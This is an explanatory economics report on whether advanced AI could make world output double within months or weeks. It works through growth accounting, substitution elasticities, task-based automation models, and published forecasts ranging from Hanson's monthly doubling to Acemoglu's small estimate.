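# Could World Output Double Within Months or Weeks?

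## What would it mean for world output to double in months or weeks?

World output is everything the world produces in a year. Economists measure it with gross domestic product (GDP), which adds up final goods and services at their market prices. Real GDP is GDP adjusted for inflation, and for the whole world it is also called gross world product. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) projected that real world output would grow 3.0% in 2026, and the fund raised that to 3.1% in October, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At about 3% a year, output doubles roughly every 23 years.

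Some writers on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) think output could come to double every year, and a few say every month or every few weeks. They start from the two main inputs to production, which are labour and capital (the equipment, buildings and infrastructure that producers use). Factories can make more capital but not more workers. If machines could do all the work that people do, the supply of workers would no longer limit growth, and the economy could grow as fast as machines can build more machines.

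### The arithmetic of doubling

Anything that grows at a steady percentage rate doubles at regular intervals. The doubling time is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the continuous growth rate, which assumes that growth compounds at every instant instead of once a year. The annual and continuous rates are nearly equal when growth is slow, but they diverge as it speeds up. Growth of 3% a year is a continuous rate of 0.0296, so output doubles in 23.4 years. An economy that doubles every month grows by 409,500% a year, and the more useful figure is its continuous rate of 12 times 0.693, or 8.3.

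| Pace of growth | Continuous rate per year | Doubling time | Output after one year (now = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% a year | 0.03 | 23 years | 1.03 |
| 30% a year | 0.26 | 2.6 years | 1.3 |
| Doubling every year | 0.69 | 1 year | 2 |
| Doubling every month | 8.3 | 1 month | 4,096 |
| Doubling every week | 36 | 1 week | about 4.5 quadrillion |

If world output doubled every month for a year, it would grow 4,096-fold. At the present pace of 3% a year, that much growth would take about 280 years, until the early 2300s.

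Even much slower growth compounds into large changes. Moll and Imas (2026) suggest in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* first asking how much richer people will be in fifteen years, then working out the growth rate. People would be twice as rich by then with growth of 4.7% a year, and ten times as rich with 16.6%. At the higher rate, they would be a hundred times as rich in thirty years.

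Writers on the subject usually define "explosive growth" as growth above 30% a year. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, applies that threshold to gross world product. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use a stricter definition that requires world product to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. This excludes rebounds, such as when an economy loses half its output in a disaster and then doubles it to return to its earlier level.

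Annual growth of 30% would be extraordinary, with a continuous rate about nine times today's. Doubling every month would require a rate about thirty times higher than that. There are several good arguments for explosive growth, but even these can fall far short of supporting monthly doubling.

### Who claims what

The economist Robin Hanson has held the boldest position for longest. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he argued that if the next speedup in growth resembles those that farming and industry brought, the world economy would soon double in "a week to a month". On the Jim Rutt Show podcast, he estimated that an economy whose workers are software emulations of human brains would double "roughly, every month". A later post, quoted in the essay *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, describes the economy doubling "every few months or faster" after a transition of roughly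 a decade. Hanson places that transition only somewhere in the next few centuries, so his claim is much more about the pace of growth than its timing.

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note from Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar tentatively estimate that self-replicating robots would at first take about a year to double in number. They think doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder calculates that a fully automated economy using present American production methods could double its physical output roughly every year if it reinvested nearly everything, or every 20 months if it reinvested half.

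Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, is at the low end. Binder summarises his estimate as about 1% added to US GDP over ten years, and objects that it essentially assumes AI will stay at its 2023 capabilities. Spread evenly, 1% over a decade is a tenth of a percentage point a year. Moll and Imas collect forecasts between these extremes from people in and around the AI industry. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has spoken of growth of 10–15% a year, the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner of 30% and beyond, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas of outright doublings in the 2030s. Moll and Imas themselves consider 4–5% a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, and have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

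These people disagree less directly than you might think from their numbers, because they are counting different things. Hanson's figure is for the whole economy, Davidson and Hadshar count robots, Binder counts physical output such as steel and electricity, and Acemoglu's figure is for American GDP. They also assume different conditions. Binder asks what machines could do if they had already replaced every worker and their owners wanted growth above all else, while Acemoglu estimates the effect of fairly limited AI over one decade, so both could be right. Binder in effect concedes this in the more technical *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), which treats the usual forecast of slow growth as an implicit forecast that full automation will not happen.

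### One doubling or many

"Output could double in three months" could mean that output jumps once to a higher level, or that it keeps doubling every three months. Even strong evidence for a jump may provide very little information about what comes after it.

The Forethought note contains a good example of a jump. Before capable robots exist, AI could direct human workers by watching through phone cameras, advising each person in real time and replanning whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar guess that better-performing workers would roughly double physical output, better-run organisations would triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again. They round the product to a tenfold gain, or 3.3 doublings. If that gain arrived over ten months, output would double every three months, but it could not rise tenfold again in the next ten months because there is a limit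 to how efficiently people can work. Spread over eight years, the same gain would average 33% a year and exceed the threshold for explosive growth, but that growth could not continue either.

Erdil and Besiroglu also allow for this possibility. One of their three arguments for explosive growth is that a lot of automation in a short period could produce a surge in output, which they accept might be temporary.

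Timing only the first doubling can also lead us to underestimate later growth, because a process capable of rapid doubling may begin slowly. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder models the change from today's American economy to one built for growth, and finds that energy production takes about four years to double the first time and about two years the second.

For output to keep doubling, extra output has to go back into production and raise capacity by the same proportion each time. Whether it does depends mostly on what happens to labour.

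### Three cases

Erdil and Besiroglu use a standard formula in which output equals A × L^0.7 × K^0.3, where L is labour, K is capital and A is total factor productivity. Total factor productivity is the output from each combined unit of labour and capital.

In the first case, labour and capital are both fixed, so output can double only if A doubles. The same people with the same machines and buildings would have to produce twice as much, and under monthly doubling they would have to double their output again about four weeks later. Most of the tenfold gain from AI-directed work would count as growth in A.

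If capital grows while the workforce stays the same size, each additional investment raises output by less. Davidson explains that if machines are added without workers, everyone eventually has as many machines as they can handle. Under the formula, with labour and productivity fixed, capital must grow about tenfold to double output, because ten raised to the power 0.3 is roughly two. The next doubling takes another tenfold increase. To double output every month this way, the capital stock would have to double more than three times a month, and the investment would have to come from output that was growing far more slowly than the stock.

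If machines can replace labour entirely, doubling the machines also doubles the workforce, so output doubles and diminishing returns to capital disappear. In the simplest version, from Trammell's *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026), each robot can build A new robots a year when it does nothing else, and the economy reinvests a share s of its output. The number of robots then grows at the rate s × A, minus the share that wears out each year. Growth continues at that rate even without new inventions.

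This third case is the only one in which ordinary reinvestment produces steady doubling by itself, but the doubling is not necessarily fast. For output to double every month, s × A after wear must equal 8.3. Even if nobody consumed anything, the machines (along with the factories, mines and power stations that support them) would have to produce more than eight times their own stock every year. This case also assumes full automation, meaning that machines can do every task in production that people now do.

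### Doubling of what?

Output consists of millions of products, although this report has so far treated it as a single quantity. When production of some of them grows enormously while their prices collapse, real GDP and physical output can grow at very different rates.

In a hypothetical economy with two products, each priced at 1, people buy 90 units of services and 10 gadgets. A year later, factories make 1,000 gadgets instead of 10, the price of a gadget has fallen to 0.01, and services have not changed. People still spend 90 on services and 10 on gadgets. How much has real GDP grown?

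At the old prices, output rose nearly elevenfold, from 100 to 1,090. At the new prices, it rose 11%, from 90.1 to 100. A third method, which Trammell sets out, weights the growth of each product by its current share of spending and keeps updating the weights as prices change. If gadgets stay at a tenth of spending throughout, this method gives growth of 58%. All three answers are valid, but they put different values on the extra 990 gadgets. Only the measure at old prices shows output doubling, and it shows three doublings.

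Measured GDP growth also depends on the order of events. The essay *What do GDP growth curves really mean?* uses the example of a longevity pill. If the pill starts out very expensive and gradually gets cheaper, GDP rises a lot, because statisticians value the growing quantity at the earlier high price. If the pill is very cheap from the start, it adds little to GDP, and might even register as negative growth because it destroys the existing healthcare business.

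AI already shows a gap between the growth of one product and the growth of GDP. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that American spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025, or more than 140% a year. Over the same period, the price of a given level of AI performance fell by about 94% a year. After adjusting for that, they find that AI output grew by over 2,000% a year, which means it doubled in under three months, nearly the pace in question. American GDP growth has stayed moderate, partly because most AI output is an input to other products and so is not counted separately in final GDP.

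The estimate depends heavily on the quality adjustment. Statisticians routinely make such "hedonic" adjustments. As Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI?* (2026) explains, they treat a computer or a car as a set of characteristics and compare prices with those characteristics held constant. For AI, Korinek and McKelvey use scores on benchmark tests, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how closely better scores track economic value. When answers become twenty times cheaper, the value people get from them does not obviously rise twentyfold.

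Trammell sees a deeper problem, which better data would not fix. Suppose, for example, that an economy produces only food, and its output grows by 5% a year. Someone then invents the string quartet, and performances grow by 1% a year. People are better off, since they have music as well as all the food they would have had. But as they tire of extra food and spend a larger share of their money on music, measured growth falls from 5% towards 1%. The number of robots could therefore grow explosively without real GDP doing so, if robots kept introducing new things that people wanted but whose output grew more slowly than that of the old ones. Trammell thinks full automation will probably happen, but he gives a 50% chance that real GDP growth never exceeds ten times its current rate.

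Binder measures physical output and does not convert it into GDP, because an economy in which machines make everything would radically change the prices that any conversion relies on. Physical output is a sensible measure for questions about industrial or military capacity, but Binder's yearly doubling is not a forecast of 100% GDP growth.

A doubling of physical output is hard to date because industries grow at different rates. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, machinery and primary metals double within months of full automation, because today's economy makes so little of them compared with what rapid growth demands. Construction takes somewhat longer. Electricity and other utilities take about four years if equipment runs its current hours, or 2.4 years if it runs around the clock. Household consumption does not double, because the basic version of the model holds it at today's level.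 Binder concludes that there is no single date on which "the economy doubles" and tracks energy as the best available stand-in, since everything else requires it.

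## Can output double while labour and capital stay fixed?

With the same workers and the same machines, output can double only if total factor productivity doubles. At recent rates that would take most of a century. It could conceivably happen much faster, because measured productivity partly reflects how well and how fully people use the equipment they already have. But these gains are limited, and electricity supply would probably stop them before physical output doubled.

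### Growth accounting

Economists separate the sources of growth with a method called growth accounting. It starts from a production function, which is a formula relating output to inputs. The most common one is the Cobb-Douglas function, and the formula that Erdil and Besiroglu use is an example of it:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is total factor productivity. If each input earns what it adds to output, α equals the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and differentiating over time then turns each logarithm into a growth rate:

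growth of Y = growth of A + α × growth of K + (1 − α) × growth of L

Statisticians can measure output, capital and labour, but they cannot observe A directly, so they find its growth by subtraction. In the United States in 2025, business output outside farming grew 2.6%, capital 2.7% and labour 1.1%. With α at 0.35, the two inputs account for about 1.7 percentage points of output growth, leaving roughly 0.9 for A. The official figure, based on more detailed data, is 0.8%.

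That figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), which also gives average growth of 0.9% a year from 1987 to 2025. At that rate, productivity doubles in 77 years. Even at the 1.3% a year that American businesses achieved from 2000 to 2007, doubling takes 54 years.

The world as a whole has done no better. The Conference Board's *Total Economy Database Summary Tables & Charts* (2025) attributes 2.0 points of the world's 3.2% growth in 2024 to additional capital, 0.5 to more and better-skilled labour, and 0.7 to productivity. With capital and labour fixed, productivity growth at that rate would double world output in about a century. From 2011 to 2019 productivity grew only 0.1% a year, which would double output in about 700 years. Among individual countries, Turkmenistan had the fastest average productivity growth from 2000 to 2007, at 12.4% a year,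 which would double output in just under six years.

Doubling productivity every month would require a continuous growth rate more than 900 times the American average. This would be far more than a modest acceleration of existing growth, though past averages don't prove it impossible, because they come from decades without advanced AI.

The subtraction also captures things that have little to do with technology. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, notes that the residual includes measurement errors as well as better organisation and technical progress. In 2024 the residual was negative in 14 of the 21 member countries with data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that productivity fell in 70 of 86 American manufacturing industries in 2023. Output fell in 64 of those industries, and a factory with fewer orders keeps much the same machines, so its measured productivity falls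 even though its technology has presumably not got worse. Measured productivity can also jump without any new invention when a factory puts idle machines to work.

### How much more labour or capital would it take?

Doubling productivity raises output as much as multiplying capital by 7.2 or labour by 2.9 would, with everything else fixed. This assumes that capital's share of income is 0.35, close to the figure of about a third in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023). Output is then proportional to K^0.35 × L^0.65, and 7.2^0.35 and 2.9^0.65 are both about 2.

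A fixed workforce does not by itself rule out a large increase in output, because each worker can get more done. Labour can be measured as "effective" labour, meaning the number of workers multiplied by how much each gets done. A tool or technique that lets each person do the work of three triples effective labour without adding workers. Economists who count only workers and hours would record the extra output as higher total factor productivity. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, a tenfold rise in effective labour would give about 4.5 times the output (10^0.65) from the same capital.

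Trammell and Korinek estimate that labour-augmenting technology in the developed world has grown about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution. At that rate, a 2.9-fold rise takes 54 years. AI might deliver it much faster, but output would then double only if the existing machines could handle the extra work.

### When machines cannot keep up

Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, output can rise without limit as labour grows, even if capital stays fixed. This is unrealistic for a bus company with ten buses, which could not carry unlimited passengers just by hiring more drivers.

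Economists relax this assumption with the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how readily one input replaces another. If wages rise 10% relative to the cost of capital and firms respond by using 5% more capital per worker, σ is 0.5. At zero, inputs work only in fixed proportions. At one, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. The general version, which has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), is:

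Y = A × [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K and L are measured relative to their present levels, so both start at 1. When σ is below one, ρ is negative, and L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour becomes abundant. Output then approaches a ceiling of α^(1/ρ). When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the ceiling is 1/0.35, or 2.9 times present output. When σ is 0.4, the ceiling is only 2.0 times present output.

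| Elasticity of substitution | Output with ten times the labour | Output with unlimited labour | Labour needed to double output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 4.5 | no ceiling | 2.9 times |
| 0.7 | 3.4 | 11.6 | 3.2 times |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 4.3 times |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 32 times |
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 | impossible |

(Capital and productivity are fixed, capital's share is 0.35, and present output is 1.)

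Adding capital to a fixed workforce can raise output even less, because labour has the larger share. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited capital raises output by only 54%. Doubling output takes a 7.2-fold increase in capital under Cobb-Douglas, but it takes more at lower elasticities, and below about 0.62 no amount of capital would be enough.

Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour help show which row of the table is right. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) collected 3,186 of them from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, close to Cobb-Douglas, but the noisiest estimates tended to be the largest. This suggests that researchers and journals favour large, statistically significant results. Correcting for this publication bias lowered the mean to 0.5. Giving more weight to the methods Gechert and colleagues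 consider best lowered it to 0.3, with a confidence interval reaching up to 0.6.

Other estimates are higher. In *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, Oberfield and Raval (2021) used data on individual plants to build up an estimate of 0.5–0.7 for American manufacturing, with a slight decline since the early 1970s. Erdil and Besiroglu cite another review with a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87. At 0.3, output could never double with existing capital and technology, while at 0.7 the same capital could in principle support nearly twelve times the output. All of these estimates come from fairly ordinary changes in wages and prices, so applying any of them to a tenfold rise in effective labour is a large extrapolation.

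The lower values are probably the better guide for a change that takes weeks or months. *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (2026), which covers production inputs in general, explains that substitution gets easier over time as firms redesign their mix of inputs, retool and approve new suppliers. It adopts a short-run range equivalent to elasticities of 0.5 to 0.8 for whole industries within a country. It also cites data from Indian plants in which the elasticity between broad types of materials was well above one in the long run but much lower over shorter periods.

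A single plant may need labour and machines in nearly fixed proportions. An industry is more flexible because production can move between plants that use different proportions, but that movement takes time. Retooling often means buying new tools, so some of the flexibility in long-run estimates comes from changing the capital stock, which is ruled out when capital is fixed.

### Running existing plants for longer

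The CES ceiling has a physical counterpart in the number of hours a machine can run. A machine that runs for one shift a day can produce more if it runs for three, but then there are no more hours to add.

In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder collects American figures on how many hours a week plants operate. Of the 168 hours in a week, construction works about 40, mining 46, and utilities the equivalent of 140. If each industry could run continuously at its present hourly rate, construction output would rise to 4.2 times its present level and mining output to 3.7 times, but utilities could supply only 20% more.

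The figure for mining is probably too optimistic. The 46 hours come from a survey of how long employees work, and a mine with two or three shifts runs for far longer than any one miner works. Binder also uses the Federal Reserve's estimates of capacity utilisation, which compare actual output with what plants could sustain. By these estimates, mining runs at 85% of capacity and could produce only 18% more, while utilities run at 73% and could produce 37% more.

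Power supply would therefore stop a general expansion early, on either measure. A steel mill that runs for three times as many hours uses about three times the ore and electricity, and in Binder's model, too, each ton of steel takes the same materials and energy however long the mill runs. Factories could use spare generating capacity at night, when demand is low, and governments could divert some power from households. Services that use little electricity could also expand further than steel or cement. But if power stations can deliver only 20–37% more, physical output cannot double unless producers also get about 1.5 to 1.7 times as much from each unit of electricity.

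Running plants for longer also takes more labour. A building site that moves from 40 hours a week to 168 needs more than four times as many crew-hours. With a fixed workforce, those hours have to come from other jobs or from workers finishing their present tasks sooner. Binder notes that equipment with moving parts wears out roughly in proportion to how much it produces, so maintenance would also rise, and some of the extra output would have to go into replacing worn equipment.

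Even the most extreme mobilisation leaves some machines idle. When American manufacturers report to the Census Bureau what they could produce in an emergency, with plants staffed day and night, they still allow for maintenance, tool changes and cooling. Robots might shorten those pauses, but cutting tools would still wear out and hot equipment would need to cool.

### Could AI-directed workers raise output tenfold?

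The extra working time might come from AI-directed labour, as in the Forethought note. Davidson and Hadshar reach their tenfold estimate by multiplying factors of 2 for better workers, 3 for better-run organisations and 2 for more manual workers, then rounding down from 12.

The estimate for individual workers is based on studies of how much performance varies within a firm. In one study, covering mostly manual jobs, a worker one standard deviation above the mean produced 1.2 times the average. A worker three standard deviations above the mean would therefore produce 1.6 times the average, and a similar study implies 1.9 times. If performance follows a normal distribution, only about one worker in 700 is that good. A factor of 2 therefore assumes that AI could bring the average worker slightly above today's very best. That may be possible in jobs where workers differ mostly in knowledge,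 such as diagnosing faults in machines. It seems much less likely where they differ in strength, stamina or manual skill.

The factor of 3 for organisations comes from differences in productivity between firms. Moving a firm up by two standard deviations would multiply its productivity by 1.7 to 3.7, according to the papers that Davidson and Hadshar consulted. They use two standard deviations instead of three because some firms owe part of their advantage to better equipment, which AI could not quickly change without advanced robots. This adjustment is sensible but probably doesn't remove the whole problem. Good firms also hire and train good workers, so multiplying the gain for firms by the gain for workers counts some of the same improvement twice.

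The last factor of 2 comes from office workers moving into manual jobs. This might well raise physical output, but it would also double the number of people producing it, so the factor does not belong in a test that holds labour fixed. Removing it cuts the estimate from about 12 to about 6.

How much of that sixfold gain would remain with existing machines depends on whether it raises total factor productivity or only makes labour more effective. Suppose better organisations triple total factor productivity and better workers double effective labour. Output would then be 4.7 times as high under Cobb-Douglas and 4.4 times as high at an elasticity of 0.5. With the lowest figures in the note, 1.5 for workers and 1.7 for firms, output would still be about 2.2 times as high on either formula. If the whole sixfold gain came only from more effective labour, output would be 3.2 times as high under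 Cobb-Douglas, but 2.2 times as high at an elasticity of 0.5 and 1.9 times at 0.4.

A doubling is therefore quite plausible in theory, but a tenfold increase with the present workforce and machines is not. The case for a doubling leaves out the shortage of electricity, and it depends on millions of people accepting constant direction by machines. Davidson and Hadshar say that the speed of adoption would depend on regulation and how well people adapt.

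### New instructions and new equipment

These estimates all depend on how much more people can produce with what they already have. Some productivity gains need only new instructions. A factory can change the order of its jobs, run a furnace at a different temperature or detect defects earlier with the machines it already owns. Once someone has worked out an improvement, others can copy it almost immediately. Software is the clearest example, since a better program can replace the old one on the same computer.

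Other gains need new equipment. A more efficient turbine does not increase electricity supply until someone builds and installs it. If capital stays fixed, the new design can spread only as it replaces machines that wear out.

That replacement is slow. In the data that *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses, equipment typically loses 10–20% of its value a year to depreciation, and structures 2–4%. At 15% a year, about 1.25% of equipment is replaced in a month. For those replacements to double total output within the month, each new machine would have to produce roughly 80 times as much as the one it replaced. Scrapping working machines early would speed up the change, but the old machines would first have to be used to make the replacements.

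Instructions spread much faster, but improvements in them have not arrived at anything like a monthly pace across the economy. Davidson and Hadshar estimated in May 2025 that the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles in a year or less. They estimated a doubling time of about two years for the computing power per dollar of AI chips, where progress requires new hardware, and one to four years for robots. AI algorithms are an unusually favourable case, because researchers can try a new one without building anything. Most of the economy is much harder to improve with software alone.

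There is also a limit to how much instructions can raise a given machine's output. Better control might eliminate the defective parts a factory throws away, but once there are none, that gain cannot be repeated. Even a perfectly managed power station cannot generate more electricity than its turbines' capacity allows.

### Could faster research double productivity in weeks?

Perhaps AI could discover better methods so quickly that these limits would matter less. Research faces diminishing returns of its own, because ideas get harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu describe this with an equation:

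growth of A = constant × A^(−φ) × I^λ

I is the amount of research effort. The larger φ is, the harder each improvement makes the next one. A λ below one means researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. The ratio λ/φ is taken to be about 0.32 for the American economy.

If there is no duplication, λ is 1 and φ is about 3.1. Starting from productivity growth of 0.9% a year, the equation implies that doubling productivity would take about 275 years of research at today's level of effort. Doubling it in one month would require about 3,300 times as much effort. With enough duplication to make λ 0.5, it would require nearly 2.8 million times as much.

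The world already employs millions of researchers, so 3,300 times as many would mean billions. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers at most. The stock of AI chips has grown a lot since then, and AI researchers might be much more productive than human ones, so the hardware estimate alone does not rule out that much research. The equation is also extrapolated from decades in which research effort grew gradually. Even if it overstates the research effort needed by a factor of ten, doubling productivity in a month would still take hundreds of times the present effort.

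More researchers may also not be enough if they have to wait for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this using data on AI companies. One version of its model treats computing power as a general research input and finds an elasticity of substitution of about 2.6 between computing power and researchers. At that value, adding researchers could speed up AI progress a great deal even with a fixed stock of chips. Another version assumes that progress depends on experiments close to the size of the largest models. It finds an elasticity of −0.1, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and in that case additional researchers would achieve almost nothing without more computing power.

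The data are better for the optimistic version, but AI research experiments run on computers. Someone developing a new cement or a longer-lasting cutting tool has to make it and test it, and simulations can remove only some of that work. Davidson and Hadshar expect that progress in some technologies won't accelerate until robots have greatly expanded the laboratories and other facilities for testing them.

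Once the research is done, producers still have to adopt the results. The Bureau of Labor Statistics treats productivity as a long-run measure partly because changes to production take time to put into practice. AI could shorten the planning and training, but a process that needs new equipment could not become productive before that equipment exists. A doubling in weeks would therefore have to come almost entirely from methods that work in existing plants, and those plants would need to adopt them at nearly the same time.

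### Why a second doubling would be harder

Doubling physical output once with fixed inputs would require three changes together. AI would have to raise the performance of workers and firms by at least the lower figures in the Forethought note. Plants would have to run much longer, with workers using the time they saved for extra shifts. Producers would have to get at least 50% more output from each unit of electricity. All of this might happen over a few years, and conceivably faster if governments treated it as an emergency. There is no evidence that adoption could happen fast enough to do it in weeks.

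A second doubling could not come from the same sources as the first. Builders who had gone from 40 hours a week to 168 would have no hours left to add, and power stations would already be running at full capacity. Workers who had caught up with the best of today's workers would have to double their performance again. Under Cobb-Douglas, two doublings require 8.4 times the original effective labour, compared with 2.9 times for one. At an elasticity of 0.5, the second doubling is impossible because output cannot exceed 2.9 times its present level, and two doublings would take it to four times. Raising productivity through research would also become harder. In Erdil and Besiroglu's equation, with no duplication, the second doubling of productivity takes nearly nine times as much research as the first.

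Better use of existing workers and machines is therefore a one-time gain, which economists call a level effect. It could give the world much more output to invest in new factories and power stations, but the growth that followed would come from adding capital.

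## What if machines can do most tasks but not all?

New capital raises output slowly when a fixed workforce has to operate all of it. It can raise output much more if machines take over work that people do now. But even if machines did 90% of that work, the remaining 10% could still limit total output. That limit could be about three times present output or a hundred times, depending on how well tasks substitute for one another and where the displaced workers go.

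### Tasks that depend on each other

Economists who study automation usually treat production as a list of tasks, each of which people or machines can do. To build a house, for example, a builder has to dig foundations, pour concrete, install wiring and pass an inspection. A machine that digs a foundation in one minute saves the cost of digging, but each additional house still needs the other tasks done before it is finished.

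Task models apply the CES formula to tasks instead of to capital and labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, then measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is 0.5, total output grows by a factor of one divided by a sum. Each group of tasks adds to that sum its share of costs divided by the factor by which its own output has grown.

Suppose machines become almost infinitely productive at tasks that make up 90% of costs, while nobody can improve the other 10%. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output can rise at most tenfold. If the tasks that don't improve make up half of costs, output can only double. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive the general limit, (1/f)^(σ/(1−σ)), where f is the share of costs that does not improve and σ is the elasticity. They prefer an elasticity of 0.3, at which an unimproved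 10% would limit output to 2.7 times its present level.

Growth fades long before output reaches the ceiling. In the half-and-half case, if the output of the improving tasks doubles every month, total output rises 33% in the first month, 20% in the second, 11% in the third and 6% in the fourth. After a year, the output of the machines' half of the tasks is 4,096 times its starting level, but total output has not quite doubled.

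Growth slows because the automated tasks get cheaper faster than buyers increase their use of them. Their share of spending falls from 50% to 11% within three months, so further gains in them add less and less to output. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who observed that services such as teaching and live performance keep getting more expensive relative to manufactured goods because productivity in those services barely grows. In the long run, the slowest-improving essential tasks determine how fast total output grows.

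Computers seem to have followed this pattern. Jones and Tonetti note that a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to about 3%. An elasticity below one would produce that decline. Spending on AI computing has recently surged despite collapsing prices, which suggests an elasticity above one, but it is still a small part of the economy.

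### What if displaced workers move?

These ceilings assume that people and equipment stay in their current tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu let all inputs move into the tasks that machines cannot do. If those tasks are a tenth of the total, each gets ten times the people and equipment, and the ceiling rises from tenfold to a hundredfold. If they are half the total, it rises from twofold to fourfold. If f is the share of tasks that machines cannot do, moving all inputs multiplies the ceiling by 1/f at any elasticity.

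| Share of costs that machines cannot improve | σ = 0.5, nobody moves | σ = 0.5, everything moves | σ = 0.3, nobody moves | σ = 0.3, everything moves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 25% | 4 | 16 | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| 10% | 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 5% | 20 | 400 | 3.6 | 72 |

(Maximum output, with present output as 1.)

The hundredfold figure is generous because it assumes buildings and equipment can move between tasks as freely as people. If only workers can move, they earn 65% of all income, and people do all the remaining tasks, the ceilings at an elasticity of 0.5 fall from 100 and 4 to 65 and 2.6. Workers also need time to change jobs. An accountant could learn to wire houses, perhaps faster with AI guidance, but probably not within a month. The columns in which nobody moves are therefore the better guide to what could happen over a few weeks.

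Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so infinitely productive software would add about 2% to output at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Jones and Tonetti also consider infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP. Output would then rise 50% at the same elasticity, but only 19% at an elasticity of 0.3. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports the 19% figure from Charles Jones's latest article.

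Those figures apply if the displaced office workers stay idle. If they all took up physical work instead, and office work, physical work and capital each accounted for a third of GDP, output would rise 48% at an elasticity of 0.3 and double at 0.5. So AI that could do every desk job, but had no robots, might roughly double output with the existing capital stock, after a huge number of workers changed occupations.

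### The case for slow growth

The 2019 chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, uses a task model to explain why two centuries of automation have not made growth explode. In Trammell and Korinek's account of the mechanism, each time the share of tasks that only people can do halves, the same workforce can put twice as much labor into each remaining task. With plenty of capital, output then grows at the automation rate (the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year) divided by 1 − σ. A constant automation rate therefore produces constant growth, even as machines come to do nearly every task.

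Charles Jones returned to the chapter's models in a 2025 talk that reused its title, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. His 2026 papers build the argument around "weak links", an idea that Jones and Tonetti trace to work by Michael Kremer in 1993 and by Jones in 2011. The image comes partly from the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed when a brittle rubber seal failed, even though its other parts worked. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones points out that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He expects growth to accelerate, but only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

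To estimate how far automation has gone, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's research tool list the essential tasks in several American industries and judge which ones machines performed in each decade. By this count, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. In the computer industry the rate was 4.2%. They estimate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, at least 87% of later productivity growth would not have happened.

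The measurement is shaky, and they themselves call it "heroic". If the true automation rate was half their estimate, the minimum gap between the rates at which machines and people improve falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The broad pattern seems more secure than the numbers, since machines clearly took over a great many tasks while growth stayed near 2%.

In Jones and Tonetti's forecasts, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation continues at its historical pace. In a faster scenario, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth then reaches 13% around 2040, according to Jones (2026), a later talk also called *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. If machines can do every task, income becomes infinite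 before 2060.

Infinite income is an artefact of a model with no limits on materials or building times. But before income becomes infinite, growth has to pass through every finite rate, including one that doubles output each month. So even in the best-known model of why automation leads to slow growth, output doubles very fast once no weak links remain.

### Acemoglu's small number

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) finds a much smaller effect using Hulten's theorem, under which a productivity gain in one part of the economy raises total productivity by roughly the size of the gain times that part's share of GDP. Acemoglu estimates that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, and that firms would find it worthwhile to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He estimates that this would cut the labour cost of the automated tasks by 27%, and their total cost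 by about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% after a decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

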